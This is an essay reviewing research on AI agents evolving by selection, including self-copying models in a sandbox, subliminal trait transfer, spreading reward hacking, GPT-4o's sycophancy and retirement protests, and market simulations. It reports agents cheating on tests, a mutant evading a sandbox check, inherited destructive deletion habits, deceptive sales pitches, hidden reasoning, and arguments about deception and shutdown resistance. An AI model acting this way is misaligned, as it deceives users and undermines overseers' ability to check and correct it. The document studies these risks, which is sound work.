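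Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote a genome of 1,791 bytes that trains a network with about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because nearly any change breaks a program. One mutant saved its offspring under a garbled file name, where the sandbox didn't look. Hintze then added about 1,000 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. One mutant reproduced even though the word "ever" had changed to "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling.

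To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze needed a poor copier and mutations with small effects. The new ancestor calculated its settings, such as the width of its network and how fast it learned, from 48 lines of arithmetic in comments. A mutation in these lines could change a setting without breaking the program. Only about 5.5 percent of this ancestor's offspring were exact copies. A hundred models at a time received equal amounts of computing power, and each used whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. The sandbox drew the next hundred models at random from all the offspring. The ancestor had enough computing power left for 24 offspring, so it produced about 1.3 exact copies on average, barely enough to replace itself.

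After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which joined two lines of arithmetic into one that the program skipped. The first mutation made the network wider and the second made it learn faster, and both spread to every model that could still reproduce. The population nearly died out in the first three generations, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

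An earlier version of the experiment ended in extinction. The fewer resources a model used to copy itself, the more often it became a parent, whether or not its copies worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, and in generation 18 no model could reproduce. Fitness therefore has to be based on viable copies.

### Adaptation and drift

Hintze next followed single lineages over hundreds of steps. One genome included 64 letters that encoded a controller for a simple game where the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The player has a blind spot and can't tell the two sizes apart at a glance, so a good controller has to remember what it saw earlier. At each step the sandbox scored the controllers of 20 offspring and continued from the highest-scoring offspring that could itself reproduce. The score rose from 0.475,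 about what a random controller gets, to a perfect 1.0 at step 107. This took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

The lineage adapted quickly because its genome confined most of the variation to the controller. By design, its training code changed about 4 of the 64 letters in each offspring, and on average 16 of 20 offspring copied everything else exactly. Engineers do much the same when they edit one instruction in a prompt and leave the rest unchanged.

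Material that selection did not act on gradually decayed. A second lineage, selected for copying accurately and with few resources, carried an abridged story by Ambrose Bierce. In 300 steps the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, partly because a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy. A third lineage carried 100 facts, and 26 of them mutated in the same number of steps. The model could still answer 84 of the questions. Even the lineage that mastered the game deteriorated in other ways. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and a later one damaged the code that varied the controller, leaving it unable to write three of the twelve letters it needed.

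Like Bierce's story, a safety rule that no test measures is vulnerable when copying is imperfect. The rule stays the same if a company copies the files exactly. But if the company retrains the agent or lets a model rewrite the agent's prompt, the rule can decay while the agent's test scores keep rising.

### When the weights are the genome

Copying a model's weights avoids retraining. Hintze built a model with 10,761 weights that writes a program that copies those weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the model's offspring. The program also included a controller for the block game. Hintze evolved 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The models that could reproduce went from 50 percent correct to an average of between 57 and 60 percent, then stopped improving.

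At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown. It is related to the error threshold, but chance losses in a small population make the meltdown worse. About 70 percent of the program's text was code needed for reproduction, so a mutation in the text was more likely to break the copying than to improve the controller.

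Twelve populations at this rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had commented out the end of the line that altered the weights, so the program copied the weights unchanged. The change arose independently in all twelve, using the same two characters. A model that never mutates has no broken offspring, so its descendants take over, but they can't adapt any further. When Hintze gave a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent, all 80 further populations died out.

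Selection can therefore favour perfect copying even when a lineage would later benefit from mutations. In living organisms, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep mutation rates above zero, but a computer program's mutation rate can fall to zero.

### Teaching a real language model

The models in these experiments had learned little besides their own genomes. Hintze also tested a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights and was trained by Alibaba on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Here the genome was a program that generated text from the parent and used it to train a new network, starting from random weights. The program trained the new network to match the parent's probabilities for each next token and to write out the genome.

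The child learned the genome first. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote were viable and many were exact. General knowledge transferred much less well. After two billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests. If guessing scores 25 percent on a test and the parent scores 65, recovering a third of the margin means scoring about 38. The child was more likely to keep facts its parent predicted with high confidence, and it did worse on text unlike what the parent usually writes. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent of the margin no matter how much training is added, but a straight line fits the results about equally well.

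Making this one child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. A population of 100 children with five times as much training would take about four and a half years on the same graphics card. Hintze measured only one generation of children and expects each further generation to lose more.

The small models show that a language model can meet all of Lewontin's conditions in a sandbox where the same rules apply to every genome and no one chooses the winners. They don't show that large models could evolve this way. The improvement in copying came from one population and the perfect controller from one lineage, and both began with a genome that another AI had written for the purpose. Several leading models could write such a genome, but the smallest that succeeded had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Models small enough to copy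 by teaching are therefore too small to write the copying program. Hintze is more worried about tiny models, because they would cost very little to breed and someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

### Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy

The method in the last row of the table is the closest to what companies do, but Hintze didn't test it. A model would copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a set of examples that is also inherited with changes. The copy would start with everything its parent had learned and would need one round of fine-tuning. New variants would come from changes to the examples, which are much less likely to be fatal than random changes to weights or code.

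Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face already inherit their weights from earlier models. A company passes on training examples in a similar way when it keeps them, adds new ones after customers complain, and reuses the set for its next version. Researchers have built systems with some of the same parts, such as models that write their own fine-tuning data and populations of models whose weights are merged and mutated. But Hintze knows of none that inherits, mutates and selects the training examples.

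How long a trait lasts in a lineage of fine-tuned agents would depend on what each round of fine-tuning does to it. If a round has a one-in-three chance of removing a trait with a 1.5-fold advantage, the trait is at the error threshold, even if the weights were copied perfectly. If training on the fine-tuning examples restores the trait in every round, it can last much longer. It could also survive a change of base model, because a company can fine-tune the new model on the same examples. In that case the set of examples would be a better candidate for the unit of selection than the weights.

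Hintze would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. By Lewontin's principles, a population of such models could still evolve by natural selection.

### What inherited learning adds

Inheriting learned improvements could make adaptation much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in one mathematical model. Each individual chooses between two actions. Only one succeeds in each generation, and individuals that choose the other leave no offspring. Since all individuals face the same conditions, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if the fraction of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the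 first time that choice failed.

The environment then changes, so that an action that used to succeed 40 percent of the time now succeeds 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already chooses it 60 percent of the time, and the rest still choose it 40 percent of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how quickly the population recovers the growth it loses by behaving in the old way.

| Mechanism | What happens to the majority's behaviour | Long-run rate of adaptation | Generations to remove 99% of the loss |
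|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It stays the same, and the better-adapted minority outgrows it | 0.162 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and offspring inherit the result | 0.211 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | The agent first tries a new variant, which closes up to half of the gap, and then learns as above | 0.824 | 6.2 |

The Darwinian and Lamarckian mechanisms have fairly similar long-run rates, but they take very different amounts of time because the well-adapted minority starts out so rare. Under the Darwinian mechanism, that minority takes about 114 generations to reach half the population. Learning avoids this wait because it improves the majority directly, and it would work even if no agent had the best behaviour at the start.

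With these numbers, Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian adaptation only if learning closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap in each generation. If learning closes only 1 percent, the Lamarckian mechanism takes 223 generations, which is longer than selection alone takes. In the agent-directed case, trying more variants has diminishing returns. Trying five variants per generation reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and trying twenty reduces it to about 3.7.

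The ranking depends on two assumptions that favour the faster mechanisms: learning and new variants always move behaviour in the right direction, and the Darwinian mechanism has no mutation. The model therefore compares the sorting of two existing behaviours with changes that never make behaviour worse, and doesn't test blind variation. It may fairly describe how a good engineer with a reliable test works, but it isn't evidence that agents can improve themselves this way.

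Lo and Zhao also work out what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. The agents approach it as fast as they would the right one, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Their measured performance keeps improving while some of the real loss remains. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because the minority with the right behaviour still leaves more offspring, but when the error is small, so is the minority's advantage. If the evaluator's target were 55 percent instead of 60, the model's equations imply the minority would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

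### Traits that pass through training data

Agents can also acquire traits from agents that aren't their parents. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of the study in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing incorrectly formatted outputs, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the teacher's base model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. A control student learned from a teacher that hadn't been told to love an animal.

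Students often came to name the teacher's favourite animal as their own. The effect was larger for politicians. One student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. A classifier could barely do better than chance at telling number sequences from a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. But students came to name some animals less often, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

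Dangerous habits can pass between agents in the same way. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to delete things and then had it do safe tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first an average of 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The students' rate varied from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three training runs.

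Some of this increase came from the training format, which taught students to act at once instead of investigating. When a teacher was trained in the same format to use reversible actions, its students chose destruction 6.9 percent of the time. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9 percent of attempts by the destructive teacher's students ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2 percent for students of the teacher trained to use reversible actions and 6.4 percent for the original model. An AI auditor that checked the filtered training data removed only one of 1,200 records, and the destructive habit still passed on.

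Selection can build on a trait only if the trait lasts more than one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers written by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, their first students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. After the first generation, each rate was about 10 percent lower than the one before. These percentages measure how often a model expresses the trait, not how many copies keep it, but if the two are roughly comparable, a 1.5-fold copying advantage would outweigh the later losses but not the first. The averages may also overstate how well the trait persists, because the researchers chose two of the three lineages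 for teachers whose output mostly passed the filter.

Vo and colleagues also found that a model can inherit a trait without showing it. When they removed the standard system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted toward the teacher's. A test under one prompt can therefore miss an inherited trait that appears under another.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it depends on adapters of the right size and disappears when developers fine-tune all of a model's weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in a small model whose weights were all fine-tuned, and also between models that didn't share a starting point, training data or architecture.

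Most of the other evidence suggests that transfer is strongest between related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of that skill to a student with the same base model, raising its accuracy by up to 32.5 percentage points, while a student with a different base gained nothing. Dang and colleagues transferred the deletion habit from a Llama model to a Qwen model, but the increase was 9.3 points instead of 34.3.

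A model can pass a trait to another model without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), one model scored a student model's answers during training, and the student picked up the scoring model's hidden trait through the scores.

### Cheating that spreads among teammates

Agents can also influence one another while they work, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. They could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer, which their instructions prohibited.

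In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, 34 percent of the agents who saw it still cheated.

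Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after that to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

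But the habit of cheating hardly passed to new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The weights never changed, so there was little left to inherit once the conversation and the record were gone. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

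Models also differ in how susceptible they are to copying a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat, while one of OpenAI's models went from cheating 44 percent of the time to 96 percent after seeing one. This difference is probably in the models' weights, so exact copies would inherit it. Selection could then make a population more or less prone to cheating even if no individual cheat lasted past the end of the day.

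### When shared traits count as inheritance

Transmission through data increases heritability if each lineage learns mainly from its own ancestors. Suppose two companies each train their next agent on the output of their current one. A hidden habit of the first company's agent will tend to reappear in that agent's successor but not in the other company's, even if the first company builds the successor from a base model that never had the habit. The two lineages stay different, so customers' choices between them can affect how common the habit becomes.

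If both companies train on the output of the same outside model, or use the same judge to score answers, their agents move towards that model. The differences between parents shrink, and a trait can become universal without selection, a change that belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Researchers who compared only the finished agents could easily mistake the resemblance for evidence of a recent common ancestor.

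A shared work record can weaken or strengthen inheritance within a lineage, depending on which agents read it. If agents from several companies read the same record, a cheat can spread from one lineage to another, and an agent's behaviour is then a weaker guide to its parentage. If a company gives each new team only the record of the team it replaces, the cheat could pass from team to team without any change to the agents' weights. It would then be inherited along that line of teams, and selection could act on it if the records of successful teams were copied more often.

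## What commercial selection rewards

Accurate copying keeps a trait in a lineage, but companies decide which lineages continue based on what they can measure and sell. A trait that nobody measures can still spread if it tends to accompany one that sells.

### One round of selection

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. Engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate. During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

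OpenAI checks the finished candidate in four ways. Automated tests measure its skill at mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff talk to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly cover harm that a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI also gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use it.

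The April candidate did well in the automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days after completing the release, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

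Users' approval affected this round twice. First, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This training changed the model from one version to the next, so its effect belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Approval then helped the finished candidate pass its A/B test, which is selection.

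A forum post about the episode, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, argues that release tests and training work in similar ways. In training, a change to the weights survives if it raises the reward. If a company releases only the updates that pass a check on user retention, a change survives if it keeps users, whatever its intended purpose. OpenAI lists usage among its measures but doesn't describe such a rule. The pressure from release tests is also much weaker, because training scores a huge number of answers while a release test compares two versions.

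The person who rates an agent may not be the one who pays for it or suffers from its mistakes. A business buys Fin, its customers rate it, and Intercom decides which version they all get. A false promise of a refund could please the customer and cost the business money. With ChatGPT, the same person may enjoy the flattery at first and regret the advice later. In its first statement about the update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added tests for sycophancy and agreed to block releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

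### From competition to selfish agents

Flattery spread by accident in this case, and OpenAI could undo it. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour much worse traits and make them harder to undo. The argument has six steps:

1. Companies and governments hand more work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper, and anyone who refuses falls behind.
2. Users give their agents different goals and side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. One company writes "don't break the law", and a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law".
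3. Agents with weaker constraints generally do better because they have more options. They may seldom break the law, but they can when it pays.
4. After months without trouble, companies cut oversight to save time and money. They give agents vaguer tasks, bank accounts and control over other agents.
5. Competitors copy the most successful designs. Weak constraints spread, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown wherever these help an agent succeed.
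6. Agents start to design their successors. Generations get shorter, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less.

Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps spread their own information, often at the expense of others. An organism or agent can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. The lancet liver fluke is selfish when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

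The definition alone is not enough to show that selected traits are selfish. Any trait that selection favours helps its bearers spread, including honesty if customers pay for honesty. A selfish trait also harms somebody else, and whether a favoured trait does so depends on how agents get copied. Hendrycks lists four traits that could help an agent spread: being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence. Merely appearing useful is enough only if buyers can't distinguish it from being useful. Hendrycks also counts an agent that takes over a person's job as often selfish, which would include agents that do exactly what their buyers want.

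The third step is also conditional. An agent free to break a rule has all of an obedient agent's options and more, but it does better only if it judges well when to break the rule and the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Hendrycks allows for this by describing an agent that risks getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits".

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Developers gave up that transparency for better performance when they replaced such programs with deep learning systems. An opaque system can still be harmless, so opacity isn't evidence of selfishness.

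Evolution has also produced cooperation, such as vampire bats sharing blood with hungry neighbours, but Hendrycks doubts that the causes of cooperation would protect people from advanced AI. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection favours relatives, and AI systems are far more closely related to one another than to humans. Group selection favours groups that work well together, but a group of only AI systems might outperform one that includes humans. Moral reasoning would help only if moral truths exist, they are good for people, and AI systems act on them. These doubts apply to a future in which AI systems hardly need people. At present people decide which agents to copy, so an agent that serves them badly has to escape their notice to keep being copied.

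### Twenty agents in a market

Researchers can test whether selection produces traits that nobody asked for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) set up markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems. Each problem was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The researchers did ten runs of 25 rounds under each set of rules.

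Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they instead paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". A third, neutral condition had no money. The researchers replaced two agents in each round, choosing both the agents and their replacements' parents at random.

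| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rule. So no agent could have been scheming or even trying to save money. The markets changed the population by removing some prompts and copying others. By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

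In the neutral condition, which had copying but no selection, accuracy also rose, by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when asked to vary them. If so, biased copying could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The evidence for selection is the difference between conditions in the last round, when accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition and 57 points lower in the token market.

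### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though right and wrong answers earned the same. Biologists call this a correlated response to selection, in which selection on one trait also changes another that varies with it. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens written and accuracy was 0.82. Language models do better at long calculations when they write out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes.

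The Price equation shows how this works. Let t be the number of tokens an agent writes and z its accuracy. Suppose the number of copies it leaves, w, falls by b for every extra token and doesn't depend on accuracy at all, so that w = a − bt, where a is a constant. Then

Cov(w, z) = −b × Cov(t, z)

The payment rule does not include accuracy, but selection for fewer tokens still lowers accuracy as long as the two covary positively. If the covariance were zero, this selection would not change accuracy. Giving the agents a calculator would probably have removed the covariance, since an agent could then have been both brief and right. Predicting a market's side effects therefore requires knowing which traits are correlated in a particular model with particular tools.

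The experiment shows a correlated response in only one direction. Agents in the accuracy market wrote more tokens at the end than at the start, but not significantly more than agents in the neutral condition.

Token pricing also favored some prompts that told agents to give no reasoning and show no steps, which would have made their work harder for a person to check.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents of the token market to Hendrycks's selfish ones. The comparison fits Hendrycks's definition, because the agents spread at their customers' expense. But these customers paid full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that real buyers would tolerate this only where they can't or don't check the answers.

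### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social-media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who saw two versions of each message and chose one. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check them against the product descriptions, biographies or articles they were based on.

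El and Zou tried two training methods. The first fine-tuned the model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The second, whose results are in the table, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the trained model did no better than the original. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were harmful.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Harm measured | Share of messages, before and after |
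|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False or misleading product claims | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False or misleading product claims | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

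Harm increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, which El and Zou also measured, increased in both models. Most of the absolute rates stayed low. For sales, the paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain with a 14 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

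Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

These results don't establish that the false claims caused the wins. Qwen's sales pitches hardly won more often after training, yet misleading claims in them rose by about 40 percent. Training may have made the models less accurate in general while making their style livelier, which would be another case of correlated traits. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer who saw only the pitch had no reason to mark it down.

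El and Zou's models also changed by learning, not because some agents went bankrupt while others were copied. Their experiment shows how new variants might arise when a company trains models for approval. Whether those variants spread would depend on who buys them and what happens when a customer discovers that a case advertised as silicone is made of something else.

### Selection by wealth

Competition for money can also make agents better at their jobs. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), groups of limited agents, such as planners, executors and verifiers, solved problems without a manager. The agents in a group all used the same unchanging language model, and each had a prompt for deciding when to act, a prompt for acting, a fixed bid and a bank balance. At each step, the agents whose conditions for acting were met entered an auction. The highest bidder acted, paid its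 bid to the agent that had acted before it, and kept any reward it earned.

Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor bids 5, a verifier bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and gets 5 from the executor, for a profit of 2. The executor gets 6 from the verifier, for a profit of 1. The verifier collects the 10, for a profit of 4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 6, but the planner and executor still make the same profits. They lose income only later, once losses have eliminated the verifiers that buy from them.

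Agents also paid rent between tasks, and those with negative balances disappeared. Altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of bankrupt ones replaced them. On a set of mathematics problems, a group based on Llama-3.1-8B started at 15.9 percent correct. After training, such groups averaged 43.9 percent across runs and reached 57.0 percent in the best run. An unrestricted single agent using the same model scored 51.9 percent, which was above the groups' average but below their best run.

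The results were stronger in financial research, where the economy averaged 52.5 percent and the single agent scored 45. The economy's average fell to 26 percent without the corrected versions of bankrupt agents, and to 33.5 percent without the copies of rich ones.

Useful agents got rich here because the money ultimately came from a score for the work, such as whether an answer was correct or how much energy and time a chip design needed. Pilgrim and colleagues' accuracy market had the same feature. Qi and colleagues' main results all measure performance, so they don't show whether other traits changed. The money was also just a number that the researchers tracked, so agents couldn't spend it on computing power, as agents that paid for their own copying would.

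### When users resist a retirement

A company can't score companionship the way it scores arithmetic, but it can see whether people keep coming back. Hendrycks predicts that an agent could survive by making people reluctant to switch it off. GPT-4o came close to doing this without needing a plan of its own.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide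 to how many users felt this way.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so the protests had kept it available for about six more months. It had been available for 641 days, 451 of them as the default, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of them protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

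GPT-4o's warmth outlasted GPT-4o. OpenAI said that feedback from the model's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with improvements to personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Designers who had heard what customers wanted carried the trait into these later models. It could outlast them too, since OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, a month after GPT-4o. Researchers who counted only how long each model survived would miss most of this effect.

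*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o and found that people cited the value of long-term use as well as doubts about whether the replacement was good enough. A user whose working methods depend on one model has a sound reason to want it kept, but the company sees the same sign of demand from that user as from one who has become unhealthily dependent.

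Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. User demand and OpenAI's own criteria pushed the same trait in opposite directions, and the later models reflect both.

### Breeding for safety

Boudry and Friederich think developers and buyers can win such contests. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's minimal meaning includes breeding by people, but the expectation of selfishness comes from the second meaning, blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders who want gentle dogs can produce them, but breeders can also want aggression, as with pit bulls. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, and give the example of a weapon that an army has improved for killing.

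They also argue that a competitive market need not erode safety, citing airlines and nuclear power. Airlines compete by publishing their safety records and investigating accidents thoroughly, because passengers care about safety more than almost anything else. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, judged by deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition for cheap reactors to erode safety standards.

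These industries had different reasons to become safer. Airline passengers bear the risk of the flights they buy. Crashes are also impossible to overlook, and investigators can usually find the cause. People who buy electricity rarely choose a reactor, so the improvement in nuclear power is mainly evidence that regulation works. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation in aviation too, and they condition their conclusion on strict standards, liability laws and buyers who want safety.

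Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from both industries in two ways. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI could fail or do harm in many ways that no one has foreseen. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand deep learning. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with many uses will face many tests, all designed by people with some foresight, and that none of this gives selfishness an advantage. The token market is a partial counterexample, because its designers knew exactly what they were charging for, and a trait they weren't charging for still collapsed. They chose the task because they knew accuracy and token use go together, but most developers won't know all the links between traits in their own agents.

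The two sides disagree less about evolution than about the markets in which people will buy agents.

| Market condition | Hendrycks's outcome needs | Boudry and Friederich's outcome needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the work | Buyers often can't tell good work from work that looks good | Buyers or regulators can tell, or find out soon |
| Harm from the agent | Falls mostly on other people, or comes long after the sale | Falls on the buyer, or comes back to the seller through liability |
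| Breaking rules | Pays more than the expected penalty | Costs more than it gains |
| Traits that go with success | Include harmful ones that nobody tests for | Are mostly harmless, or developers notice them in time |
| Control of copying | Passes gradually to the agents | Stays with people |

Each set of conditions already holds for some agents. A company that uses an agent to write software can run it and will usually notice if the agent breaks it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage has no similar way to test the answer.

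Pilgrim and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much checking a market needs. Careful agents, like those at the end of the accuracy market, are wrong 6 percent of the time and write 443 tokens per answer. Careless agents, like those at the end of the token market, are wrong 90 percent of the time and write 160. If a market charges for tokens and fines wrong answers at the same rates as before, but buyers check only a fraction q of the answers, the careful agents pay 283 more per answer for tokens and the careless agents pay 500 × 0.84 × q, or 420q, more in fines. Careful agents come out ahead only if q is greater than 283/420, so buyers have to check about two answers in three. If tokens cost a tenth as much, checking about 7 percent would be enough.

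## When selection favours agents that only appear safe

Buyers can keep careless arithmetic agents out of a market by checking enough answers, because a wrong sum is easy to recognise. Unsafe behaviour is often harder to recognise, and any test for it will miss some cases. A company that discards the agents that fail its test therefore keeps both the safe agents and the unsafe ones that the test missed.

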